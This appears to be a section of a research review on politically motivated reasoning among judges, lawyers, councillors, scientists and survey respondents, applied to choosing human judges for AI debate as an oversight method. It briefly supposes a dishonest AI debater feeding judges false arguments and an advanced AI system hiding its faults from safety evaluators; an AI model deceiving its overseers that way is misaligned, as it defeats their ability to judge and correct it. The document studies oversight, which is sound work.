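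In the leak case, a police officer had disclosed confidential information from an investigation. The statute punished officials who "knowingly violate" a ban on such disclosures, and the officer said he had not known about it. Participants decided whether his ignorance was a defence. In one version, he had warned a family planning centre, which gave out free information on birth control and abortion services, that a job applicant belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned a religious centre, which counselled women on alternatives to abortion, that an applicant belonged to a pro-choice group.

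Each statute was ambiguous, so a sensible person could decide either way. But the politics of the people involved had no bearing on what "debris" or "knowingly" meant. If participants read the statute differently when the politics changed, they were responding to something legally irrelevant.

### What each group decided

Members of the public did change their reading. This is the share who found that leaving the water containers broke the law:

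| Worldview | Told the group helped migrants | Told the group was building the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 77% | 41% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 52% | 74% |

The leak case divided the public less. When the officer had helped the anti-abortion centre, 60% of egalitarian individualists and 39% of hierarchical communitarians found him guilty. When he had helped the centre that gave out information on abortion services, the two groups hardly differed.

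Whichever version they read, large majorities of lawyers and court judges agreed that the containers were not debris and that the officer had broken the law. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their worldview. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with margins of error.

| Group | Water case | Leak case | Average |
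|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 (±9) | 16 (±9) | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 8 (±20) | 15 (±18) | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | −1 (±22) | 5 (±19) | 2 (±14) |
| Court judges | −6 (±20) | −5 (±14) | −5 (±12) |

The court judges were clearly less biased than the public on these cases, but they may still have had some bias, since the margin of error allows for up to about 7 points. Kahan and colleagues calculated that the judges' answers were 20 times as probable with no bias as with a 10-point bias. Compared with a 5-point bias, the ratio was only 2.7. Someone who initially thought no bias and a 5-point bias equally likely should therefore be only 73% confident that there was none.

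The law students' results are too imprecise to show whether they were unbiased or as biased as the public. The best estimate is about halfway between the two, which would make sense if students acquire resistance to the bias gradually. Lawyers did about as well as court judges, so this resistance probably doesn't depend on experience of deciding cases. But these people chose to go to law school, and they may have differed from the public before they started.

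### Why legal training might help

Kahan and colleagues attribute the result to what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Through training and practice, lawyers learn to recognise types of case, much as strong chess players recognise types of position. This directs their attention to the facts that matter under the law. A lawyer reading the water case would notice the question of whether something useful and reusable can be debris, while an untrained reader might mainly notice a dispute about immigration.

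On this account, experts also have to keep correcting their intuitions. They review their successes and failures, which gradually improves what they notice. If that is right, long experience without such correction would give less protection.

The explanation fits the results, but it also suggests that they may not hold for questions that legal training doesn't answer. The experiment didn't test such questions. In both versions of the leak case, more than 80% of the lawyers of each worldview found a violation. Whether ignorance of the law is a defence is a familiar problem for lawyers, and most of them evidently thought they knew the answer. Political views can have little effect on a verdict when the profession already agrees on it.

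Participants also had no evidence to weigh, because they knew what the officer and the people with the water had done and only had to decide whether a rule covered it. The result is therefore encouraging about how judges in AI debates might apply words such as "debris", or "blocking" in the earlier protest experiment, but less informative about how they would treat conflicting studies of whether a gun law reduced crime.

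### The same people on climate change and marijuana

After deciding the cases, participants rated the seriousness of risks such as global warming, nuclear power, legal marijuana and teenage pregnancy. Lawyers and court judges divided by worldview on these questions, as the public did. The divisions varied in size, but not in a way that suggested legal training or experience as a court judge had reduced them.

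This counts against the idea that general education or careful thinking is enough. Court judges are well educated and do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Kahan and colleagues cite a sample of 250 state court judges who averaged 1.23 correct answers out of three, compared with about 0.65 for the public.

The researchers conclude that professional training protects people only when they are doing the work they trained for. This is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for the legal cases, where the researchers randomly varied the politics and measured the effect. For climate change and marijuana, they only asked for opinions, and lawyers with different prior beliefs could disagree even if they would all read a new study fairly. To test whether the protection stops outside legal work, researchers could give court judges a table of figures about guns or climate and randomly vary which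 side it supports.

### How court judges vote

Studies of real decisions seem to contradict the experiment. Political scientists and economists often classify American federal court judges by the party of the president who appointed them, and each decision as liberal or conservative. A ruling for a trade union counts as liberal, for example, and a ruling for the prosecution as conservative. According to Kahan and colleagues' review, these studies tend to find that ideology helps predict votes. In federal appeal courts, which usually decide cases in panels of three, the politics of a court judge's colleagues can strengthen or weaken the effect.

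One problem with these studies is that most disputes never reach a court. When both parties can foresee the result, they usually settle. Suppose 10,000 disputes arise in a year and court judges of every political background would decide 9,900 of them the same way. Those settle, and the other 100 go to court, where liberal and conservative judges would disagree about 40. The court's records would show political disagreement in 40% of cases, although it affected only 0.4% of all disputes.

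Selection can also hide bias. If all the court judges in a district shared a prejudice against tenants, tenants with good cases would learn not to sue, and the court records would contain little trace of it. Without knowing about the disputes that never reached court, researchers can't tell how far the judges' votes overstate or understate the influence of politics.

Sandroni and Katz (2025), in *The Judging Game*, extend the objection with a mathematical model of litigants and court judges. They show that under certain conditions, even rational and mostly impartial court judges will make decisions that look just like political bias or coin tosses. Because clear cases settle, studying the remaining ones carefully may not change the result, and court judges may come to regret the effort. But if they stop paying attention to the merits and litigants find out, clear cases will no longer settle,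 and careful study will become worthwhile again.

Another difficulty is that judges sometimes have to make a value judgement to apply the law. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act, forbids "restraint of trade" but does not state the ban's purpose. Justice William Douglas read it as a way to break up concentrated economic power, while Robert Bork, a law professor who later became a judge, thought it should protect consumers' welfare. Each man's reading fitted his politics, but it was also a recognised legal theory that he defended openly. A study that counts winners and losers would treat this disagreement the same as a secret wish to help one's party.

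These objections weaken the claim that court judges are generally "politicians in robes", but they are less reassuring about AI debate. People will mostly hold debates on questions they can't settle more easily, just as litigants mostly go to court over cases they can't settle privately. Judges in AI debates may therefore face many close questions, where even a slight political leaning can decide the verdict.

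### Sympathy and social science in court

A debater might also exploit errors other than political bias. Other researchers have tested court judges for hindsight bias (thinking that an event was more predictable than it was) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number affect an estimate). Much of this work is by the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the court judge Andrew Wistrich. Kahan and colleagues summarise it as showing that court judges are only partly resistant to these errors.

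The same three researchers reported in *Heart Versus Head* (2015) that court judges also favor sympathetic litigants. In one experiment, judges were more willing to accept a medical excuse for marijuana from an accountant with three children than from an unemployed 19-year-old with a criminal record. In another, they were more willing to cancel a student's credit card debts if she had run them up caring for her sick mother than if she had spent the money on spring break. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike.

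The law may justify some of this response, since the statute required a serious or debilitating condition, and the accountant had severe pain from bone cancer while the younger man had occasional mild seizures. But if sympathy did play a part, court judges of both parties may have been responding to the same irrelevant appeal, so their agreement is not enough to show that they ignore such appeals.

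An older experiment comes closer to the work of a judge in an AI debate. Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci (1999) showed court judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. They asked whether a court should admit the research as evidence, and whether it should be decisive in ruling on whether the death penalty is constitutional. Court judges' politics and prior opinions did not affect their answers about admitting the research, but did correlate with whether they treated it as decisive. Students' politics and prior opinions were related to both answers.

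Kahan and colleagues argue that the correlation among court judges may have a legitimate explanation. They note that the constitutional question depends on moral views as well as on deterrence, and that the judges may have known of other studies that pointed the other way. Both points are fair, but court judges get much more guidance from legal rules on when to admit a study than on how much to believe it, and judges in AI debates will mostly have to decide how much to believe the evidence.

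### Politicians and the services they run

Danish local councillors decide whether public or private suppliers should provide services such as schools and road maintenance, so studying them is a useful way to test whether familiarity with a subject protects people from identity-protective cognition. Baekgaard et al., in *Role of Evidence in Politics*, invited all 2,445 councillors to take a survey in late 2014, and 954 did. The choice between public and private suppliers is a long-running dispute in Danish politics, and the survey first measured how strongly each councillor favoured one or the other. It then presented tables modelled on Kahan's gun experiment.

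In one version, a public school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, while a private school had 47 satisfied and 9 dissatisfied. The private school performed better because it satisfied a larger share of its parents. When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of the councillors answered correctly, and their views on public services made no difference.

Once the labels "public" and "private" appeared, the councillors' views strongly affected their answers. The effect was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons, which covered both schools and roads. Depending on the table, an estimated 84 to 98% of the councillors whose views the figures supported most were right, compared with 38 to 61% of those whose views the figures contradicted most. These percentages are for people at opposite ends of a scale, so the gap between them isn't comparable with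 the average gap of 9 points that Stagnaro's team found among Americans. Baekgaard et al. also ran the same experiments on 1,006 Danish citizens and found an effect of about the same size, so experience of running public services had not noticeably protected the councillors.

More evidence didn't help either. In a further experiment, councillors saw one, three or five rows of results from two rehabilitation providers, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one row to 50 points with five, mainly because councillors who liked the result became more accurate while those who disliked it hardly changed. The pattern was similar when the public provider was better, but could easily have been due to chance.

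Baekgaard et al. acknowledge that some councillors may have drawn on honest beliefs about how public and private suppliers usually perform. But the researchers had asked them to answer from the table alone, and five consistent rows should have made it easier to set such beliefs aside. The councillors who disliked the result behaved more like the reader in the earlier Bayesian example who ignores unwelcome studies.

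Asking people to justify their answers had opposite effects on politicians and the public. In a related experiment on elder care, some participants learned beforehand that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed with them. The table shows the gap in accuracy between people whose views the figures supported most and people whose views the figures contradicted most.

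| Participants | No justification required | Justification required |
|---|---|---|
| 889 councillors | 35 points | 54 points |
| 2,109 members of the public | 51 points | 34 points |

The improvement among the public may have been due to chance, but the increase among councillors was statistically significant. It came from those who had been in office for at least five years, and newly elected councillors did not show it. When the figures were unwelcome, the experienced councillors more often argued from something outside the table, such as fairness.

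Politicians learn to defend the positions that voters elected them to hold, and they can lose support if they change their minds. Their experience seems to have taught them to argue well for a fixed conclusion. Lawyers also argue for a living, but Kahan and colleagues asked them to imagine that they were court judges, a role whose rules they knew. The standards that come with a role may matter more than whether the person is a professional.

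### Scientists and their own conclusions

Scientists share methods and criticise each other's work, which ought to limit the influence of politics. A large experiment provided a way to check this. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*) gave 71 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The 158 researchers, mostly sociologists and political scientists, had first said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

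The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, with results ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics, including their views on immigration, did not explain the variation. But Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, later used the same data and reported that teams favouring immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, while teams opposing it tended to find the reverse.

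The two analyses differ in how they treat the teams' choice of model. The original analysis compared researchers who had made similar modelling choices. If ideology affects results by leading researchers to choose different models, that comparison removes the effect it is meant to detect. Borjas and Breznau found that five research design choices accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the two sides.

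Before adjustment, the average results of the two sides differed little, although 11.9% of the models from anti-immigration teams showed a significant negative effect, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau estimated a much larger difference between the sides, equivalent to a move from the 16th percentile of all the results (anti-immigration) to the 63rd (pro-immigration).

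Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, dispute this. They reproduced the numbers but argued that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 results from four teams, all of which went against the ideology hypothesis. When they restored those results, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The adjustment for disciplines caused the exclusion. The model gave each combination of disciplines its own baseline, and each of these four teams was the only one with its combination. Each baseline was therefore fitted to a single team's results, so those results had no influence on the estimate for ideology. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis. The effect was significant only in the published version and two close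 variants.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions, though they note that they had already acknowledged the small sample. Adjusting for discipline is reasonable, because different fields teach different methods and may attract people with different politics. But a result that depends on how four teams are classified is too fragile to establish that ideology influenced these researchers. The data also don't show that the researchers were unbiased, because few teams opposed immigration and a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

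Judging an AI debate is closer to peer review than to choosing a statistical model, because the judge evaluates other people's research. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments on how researchers evaluate studies. In a classic experiment, psychologists reviewed a manuscript about student activists who had occupied a campus building. Half the reviewers read that the activists had greater wellbeing than other students, and half read that they had less. The manuscripts were otherwise identical, but left-leaning psychologists rated the first version more highly. In a more recent experiment, Norwegian researchers rated a fictional study of relations between majority and minority groups as better designed when its conclusion suited left-liberal views.

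These results suggest that expertise doesn't stop researchers from judging a method partly by its conclusion. The objection from prior beliefs can be raised against these results, but a study's design is the same whatever it finds, so a reviewer who rates the design lower because of the result is at least answering the wrong question.

The evidence on economists is thinner. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, note that economists have long argued about ideology's influence on their field, and that their profession's claim to neutrality had no empirical support. Borjas and Breznau mention an analysis of published articles that found a correlation between economists' language and their party politics. This correlation could arise because politics affects economists' findings, or because economists with different politics choose to study different subjects.

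Kahan and colleagues suggest that climate scientists, like court judges, probably resist identity-protective cognition in their own work. They cite surveys in which scientists were less divided than the public about climate change, but say the best way to find out would be to study the scientists themselves. The peer review experiments are a reason for caution, although they involved psychology and social science, where researchers may agree less about what makes a good study.

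### When professional habits protect people

These studies give little reason to expect education or subject knowledge to protect people against identity-protective cognition. The court judges remained divided on climate change despite their education, and the councillors misread tables about services they were responsible for. The most promising safeguard is a shared professional standard for what to disregard, learned through repeated correction. Lawyers have such a standard for interpreting statutes. Their teachers criticise them for relying on irrelevant facts, and higher courts can overturn court judges' mistaken rulings.

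This is an inference from a few professions doing different tasks. No experiment has compared how biased people become with and without a shared standard and regular feedback. The favourable evidence also depends heavily on one study with two cases.

If the inference is right, professional expertise would not protect judges from identity-protective cognition on many of the questions that people want AI debate to answer. For example, deciding whether a city should ban concealed handguns involves crime statistics, policing, law and the value of liberty. A criminologist, an economist and a lawyer would each have professional habits for part of the question, but no profession has an agreed method for combining the parts. Some of the evidence may also take years to arrive, and even then people will dispute what would have happened without the ban.

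Researchers who judge whether a new, advanced AI system is safe may also have few comparable cases to learn from, and they may never discover their mistakes if the system can hide its faults. People most need scalable oversight for questions without reliable answers, where nobody can give judges the feedback that builds professional judgement.

Developers could let judges practise on debates with known answers and show them their mistakes. This might teach judges habits that apply to any debate, such as checking whether a debater has answered the opponent's strongest point. It is uncertain whether judges would keep these habits in a debate about guns or abortion. The practice questions would need to include politically charged ones, because neutral questions don't give judges practice in accepting unwelcome answers.

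## Evidence from outside the United States

Most research on politically motivated reasoning has studied Americans and issues that divide American parties. The European evidence suggests that identity-protective cognition is not peculiar to American politics, so developers of AI debate could not avoid much of it by recruiting judges elsewhere. Danish councillors misread tables about public services, and Swedish and British participants have misread tables about immigration. The issues that provoke the bias vary more between countries than the bias itself does. Researchers have done far less work of this kind in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

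### Refugees and crime in Sweden

In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) adapted Kahan's table for 1,015 Swedish adults. The new table compared crime in communities that had taken in refugees with crime in communities that had not. The researchers set it in Norway so that participants would rely on the figures rather than their beliefs about Sweden.

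Swedish opinion on refugees did not follow the usual left-right divide, so Lind and colleagues asked people whether they saw themselves more as Swedes or as world citizens. The table shows how many in each group read the figures correctly.

| Participants | Figures showed more crime | Figures showed less crime |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly Swedes | 69.3% | 42.1% |
| Mainly world citizens | 50.5% | 62.1% |

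On average across the two groups, people were about 19 points more likely to be right when the figures fit their views. The groups did not differ reliably on a table about skin cream. The 19-point gap is about twice the 9 points that Stagnaro and colleagues found among Americans, but Lind and colleagues left out the fifth of their participants who placed themselves in the middle. The bias came mainly from people with strong views, and those who leaned only slightly towards one side showed no reliable gap.

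The question about identity may have also measured opinion. It described world citizens as people who think we share a responsibility to help everybody, whatever their nationality. Someone who agrees probably also views refugees favourably, so the experiment can't separate loyalty to a group from prior belief.

Numerate participants were more accurate overall and showed no sign of being more biased. When the figures showed more crime, the advantage of people who saw themselves as Swedes shrank by an estimated 4.3 points for each extra numeracy question answered correctly, though this was only marginally significant. When the figures showed less crime, numeracy made no clear difference to the gap.

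In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues gave 1,211 people in Sweden two tables of data on political topics. One showed that crime had fallen in communities that received refugees. People who saw themselves mainly as Swedes were 14 percentage points less likely to read it correctly than those who saw themselves mainly as world citizens. The other showed that companies with gender quotas had performed worse than companies without them. People who valued equality in the labour market above free choice were 13 percentage points less likely to read this table correctly than those who did not.

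More numerate people were less biased about refugees but, in the main statistical analysis, more biased about quotas. Since the same people took the same numeracy test, this is hard to reconcile with any general rule that ability increases bias or that it reduces bias.

Some participants also had only 45 seconds for each table, which made them less accurate on the political tables but did not clearly change the gap between the groups. Giving judges more time may therefore make them more accurate without making them less biased. However, the time pressure was mild, because even participants without a limit typically took less than a minute.

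### A British sample and a website of rebuttals

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) recruited 746 people online, most of them British. The study's table showed whether a stricter entrance policy had made recent immigrants more or less radical. They classified participants by the two worldview scales instead of by left and right, because they suspected that a single political scale would hide differences.

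Both scales predicted who would misread the table. Egalitarians and communitarians did worse when the figures showed that the stricter policy had worked, while hierarchical and individualist participants did better. Connor and colleagues call this a motivated numeracy effect, but the gap did not widen with numeracy, so it is what other researchers call a congeniality effect. Their study was poorly suited to detecting any widening, because they ran out of money before reaching the 1,600 participants they had planned for, and because the average participant solved 5.4 of the seven numeracy problems, which left little room to distinguish the most able.

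Before seeing the table, every participant spent ten minutes researching either medical treatment or immigration policy, depending on which table they would get. In half of the experimental conditions, participants used rbutr, a website that resembles a crude form of debate because it pairs online articles with articles that rebut them. In the other half, they searched the web however they liked. Connor and colleagues hoped that this active reasoning would reduce bias.

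People who used the website read the tables no more accurately than people who did their own searches. Everyone did one or the other before seeing a table, so the experiment can't show whether either helped. Overall accuracy was 43%, about the same as in Kahan's original experiment, so a large benefit seems unlikely. Some participants found the website hard to use or broken. Participants also read about a topic in general, whereas an honest debater would point out the mistake in a particular reading of a particular table.

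Simplifying the data may help more. In *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster from Stockholm University, Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported that people's first conclusions from a political table fitted their ideology, but that this bias dropped significantly when they saw a simplified version. Baker and colleagues had found that Americans remained biased even on easy tables. The two results are compatible if simplifying the figures removes only part of the bias.

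### Experiments beyond Europe

According to Connor and colleagues, Nurse and Grant (2019) found motivated numeracy among 504 Australians who read tables about climate change. Connor and colleagues use that term loosely when describing their own result, so they may mean only that the Australians were biased, not that the most numerate were more biased than the rest.

There appear to be few published experiments with tables of this kind from Asia, Latin America and Africa. The nearest substitute is a study by Spampatti, Hahnel and Brosch (2024), *Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements*. They analysed the answers of 1,721 people in twelve countries, including India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Nigeria and South Africa. Participants marked 20 climate statements as true or false. Ten were true and ten were false, and in each group five supported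 climate action and five favoured delay.

More conservative participants accepted false statements that favoured delay more often, but politics made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the other three kinds of statement. In a second group, which first read 20 real examples of climate disinformation, conservatives were also somewhat more likely to reject true statements that favoured action, although the correlation was only 0.14 and the researchers described the evidence as suggestive.

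This second result matters for AI debate because a dishonest debater could also produce a stream of false arguments. But in this study, no opponent answered the disinformation. Spampatti and colleagues estimated a single effect of ideology for all twelve countries, so we can't tell from it whether Nigerians or Indians responded as Americans did.

### Ideology, education and climate beliefs

Surveys cover many more countries than experiments do, and on climate change they make the United States look unusual. A 2016 survey in 25 countries and territories asked people how left-wing or right-wing they were and whether they thought humans were causing climate change. The correlation between being on the right and doubting human responsibility was 0.44 in the United States, 0.30 in Australia, 0.20 in Japan and 0.08 in the United Kingdom. In India it was −0.20, so people on the right were slightly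 less sceptical than people on the left.

The average correlation was 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in scepticism, whereas politics accounted for about 19% in the United States. Each national sample had only about 160 usable participants, so each country's correlation has a margin of error of around 0.15. Even so, the American correlation was clearly larger than that of every other country except Australia.

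Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed (2020), in *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, used the same data and two larger surveys, one of 22 European countries and one of 45 countries worldwide. They tested whether education widens the political divide, as Kahan's work on science literacy had suggested for the United States. The combined data covered more than 100,000 people in 64 countries.

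In most countries, more educated people were more likely to accept climate change and regard it as serious, whatever their politics. In highly developed countries, this relationship was weaker on the right. For example, the estimated effect of education on awareness of climate change was 0.30 among Europeans with left-wing views on cultural questions and 0.16 among those with right-wing views. The gap between left and right was therefore wider among more educated people, even though education was associated with more acceptance and concern on both sides.

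Ellwood (2020) reports in *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* that education was associated with less acceptance of climate change on the right only in a few highly developed countries, such as the United States. The researchers told Science in Poland, in *Education and political views*, that this pattern was "very rare and mainly confined to the American context".

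The effects were also modest. In Czarnek and colleagues' main models, education, ideology, age, gender and national development together accounted for only about 2 to 5% of the variation in people's answers. The effect of education differed most by political ideology for views on climate policies. Those views depend on values as well as facts, since a person can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a tax on petrol.

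Other surveys have found similar results. Time's *This Factor Predicts What People Think About Climate Change* describes an analysis of Gallup data from 119 countries. Education was a key predictor of how people saw the risk in 62% of those countries, with the United States and a few other English-speaking countries as exceptions. In *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries. People on the right trusted climate scientists less, especially in English-speaking countries. The divide was slightly wider among more educated people, but this difference was uncertain.

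Findings on immigration may differ. Judging by its title, *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* (Savadori, Dickson and colleagues, 2022) reports that all three abilities divide people further on the issue.

### What the surveys cannot show

Like the American survey on science literacy and climate risk, these surveys show correlations and can't show how people weigh evidence. There is better causal evidence on education as a whole. *Human Capital and Climate Change* (Angrist, Winseck and colleagues, 2024) used changes in compulsory schooling laws in 20 European countries to estimate the effect of an additional year of school, and found that it substantially increased acceptance of climate change and support for climate policies. This average effect could hide differences between left and right, and it doesn't show how people weigh a new study.

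A survey can also miss a bias that everyone shares. Suppose nearly everyone in a country dismisses evidence that its army once massacred civilians. The survey would find no gap between groups, and a panel of judges from that country might all agree on the wrong answer.

### Why the same issue divides some countries and not others

The variation may arise partly because parties sort themselves differently, so a belief can mark group membership in one country but not in another. In the United States, opposition to climate policy became part of being a Republican, and voters could learn this from politicians and the media. In Poland, education affected people's views of climate change in 2016 while politics played only a small role, according to Science in Poland.

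The response to ozone depletion suggests that such divisions are not inevitable. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists warned that CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. The remedy was government regulation of industry, which individualists should have disliked for the same reasons they dislike climate policy. Some chemical companies and politicians did question the science, but no large popular movement of ozone sceptics followed. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, so fewer people had a reason to turn the science into a political cause.

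If economic interests explain the difference, ideology should matter more in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels. In the 25-country survey, correlations were indeed stronger where carbon emissions per person were higher. But Czarnek and colleagues did not find this pattern within Europe. Emissions there made no clear difference to how strongly left-right politics predicted beliefs about the causes of climate change, and politics predicted support for climate policy more strongly in countries with lower emissions. Dependence on fossil fuels may help explain why America and Australia stand out without explaining much about the differences among European countries.

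### Whether the scales measure the same thing

Comparisons between countries also depend on people understanding the questions in the same way. In some communist and formerly communist countries, "left" and "liberal" can be unrelated or even opposite labels, because the left there once meant the ruling party. Czarnek and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with separate measures of cultural and economic views.

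Even in Western Europe, the usual left-right scale can miss the relevant division. Lind and colleagues found that about 86% of supporters of the Moderate Party, Sweden's main centre-right party, placed themselves on the right, but only 51% saw themselves mainly as Swedes. Had the researchers measured only left-right position, they would have found a weaker bias about refugees.

The worldview scales raise the same problem. To measure hierarchy, Connor and colleagues asked people, among other things, whether they agreed that criminals and welfare cheats get all the breaks at the expense of the average citizen. This statement reflects American arguments about welfare, and agreeing with it may mean something different in a country where almost everybody receives benefits. Researchers often check whether the answers to a scale's questions correlate within each country. In the 25-country survey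 the answers mostly did, though somewhat less strongly outside the West. But a scale can pass this check and still fail to identify the groups whose approval people care about.

A weak correlation with left-right ideology does not prove that a country's judges would be fair, because they may be loyal to a religion, region, caste or nation that the questionnaire did not cover.

### What this means for recruiting judges

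Developers cannot use one list of politically sensitive topics for judges everywhere. A debate about concealed handguns may be politically charged for Americans but fairly neutral for Swedes, while one about refugees and crime may be charged for both. Developers would have to test each topic in every country where they recruit judges, using the groups that matter there. Kahan's team ran one experiment on climate change and geoengineering with both American and English participants, but such direct comparisons are rare.

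The existing experiments with human judges of AI debates recruited English speakers. Politics seems to influence views on climate change most in English-speaking countries, so results on that topic may overstate how biased judges elsewhere would be. On other topics the results could understate it, because a bias that is common in Denmark or India would not appear in them. A model trained to predict the verdicts of judges from one country could also reproduce those judges' biases in answers for users everywhere else.

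## Framing evidence so that it affirms the listener's identity

The argument against human judges rests partly on the premise that a debater's framing can trigger or prevent identity-protective cognition. If people reject evidence because accepting it would set them against their group, they should accept it more readily when it is framed to avoid that conflict. Researchers have tried four kinds of identity-affirming framing: pairing evidence with a policy the listener likes, having someone who shares the listener's values present it, putting a position in the listener's moral terms, and affirming the listener's worth beforehand. Early experiments reported large effects, but later, larger ones have mostly found small effects that differ little between political parties. Language models seem to persuade people mainly by giving them information.

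### A policy the listener likes

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people often deny a problem because they dislike the usual remedy. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy to address the warming. According to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market. The policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs.

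Liberals behaved similarly when the subject was violent home break-ins. Supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen if the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is a very imprecise estimate, because the experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each. Even if half of the largest sample were Republicans, divided equally between the two policies, the margin of error would be more than 18 points. Prior beliefs may also explain part of the difference, since a forecast presented alongside a tax may look less trustworthy to people who already distrust campaigners.

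Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, ran a much larger test, with about 1,500 people each in the United States and England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a large scale to offset global warming, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists, who value industry, to find climate science less threatening when geoengineering was one of the remedies.

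Everyone evaluated the same scientific article, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Beforehand, each person read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights.

The working paper *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* reports that people with opposing worldviews disagreed less about the article after reading the geoengineering story than after reading the one about emission limits. But the geoengineering group disagreed about as much as the group that had read about traffic lights. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a threatening frame can increase disagreement than that an affirming one can reduce it below its usual level.

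The framing also affected both sides. Compared with people who had read about emission limits, hierarchical individualists in the geoengineering group rated the article 0.17 points more valid on a standardised scale, while egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points less valid. The average hardly changed, so a panel of judges drawn equally from both sides would have disagreed less but been no readier to accept the article.

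Kahan and colleagues interpret the smaller disagreement as a sign of more open-minded engagement. Disagreement may also have shrunk because egalitarian communitarians became warier of the article once it came with a remedy they disliked. In that case, if the article was sound, the framing helped one group judge it correctly but made the other group's judgment worse.

### A speaker who shares the listener's values

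In 2007, American states were debating whether to require schoolgirls to be vaccinated against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. For *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) asked 1,538 American adults to rate the vaccine's risks and benefits. Some read no arguments. Others read one argument for mandatory vaccination and one against, with no named author. The largest group read the same two arguments under photographs of two fictional professors.

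Each professor had a list of books that revealed his worldview. The hierarchical individualist had written *Why Big Government Doesn't Work*, and the egalitarian communitarian had written *People Before Profit!* The researchers randomly assigned each professor an argument for or against the vaccine.

The table gives the estimated ratings on a four-point scale, where higher numbers mean that people saw more risk relative to benefit.

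| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no named authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both arguments, each from the expected advocate | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both arguments, advocates equally close to the reader | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Both arguments, advocates swapped | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

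When each group heard the unwelcome argument from the advocate who shared its values, the two groups nearly agreed. Swapping the advocates reduced the gap by 0.67 points, with a margin of error of about 0.47, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The estimates come from a statistical model that assumes persuasion increases by the same amount with each step closer in values, and the swapped and expected pairings are the model's extremes.

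The second row is discouraging for AI debate, because a balanced pair of arguments widened the gap from 0.16 to 0.57 even though the advocates' identities played no part. However, participants read only one paragraph from each side, and neither advocate answered the other. The experiment also did not establish which group ended up closer to the truth.

Kahan and colleagues advise against staging debates with unexpected advocates, since people who suspect manipulation may conclude that the position is weak. Their example is Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered mandatory HPV vaccination in 2007. His support seemed likely to reassure other conservatives until people learned that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues prefer to have advocates with varied outlooks on both sides, each sincerely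 believing what they argue.

In AI debate, a speaker's apparent identity is hard to use as evidence, because a system may argue for whichever answer it is given. A judge can treat a conservative politician's support for a liberal policy as informative because it goes against the politician's interests. An AI debater gives up nothing by adopting a conservative manner, so the manner is not evidence for its answer.

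The speaker may nonetheless affect people more than the way a policy is described, as the title of *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) indicates. The paper reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters that varied both.

### The listener's moral terms

According to moral foundations theory, people base moral judgements on concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals put more weight than conservatives on harm and fairness, and less on the other three. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, suspected that environmental campaigns fail with conservatives because the messages are mostly about harm. When research assistants rated 51 campaign videos and 232 newspaper opinion articles, harm and care were the most prominent moral themes.

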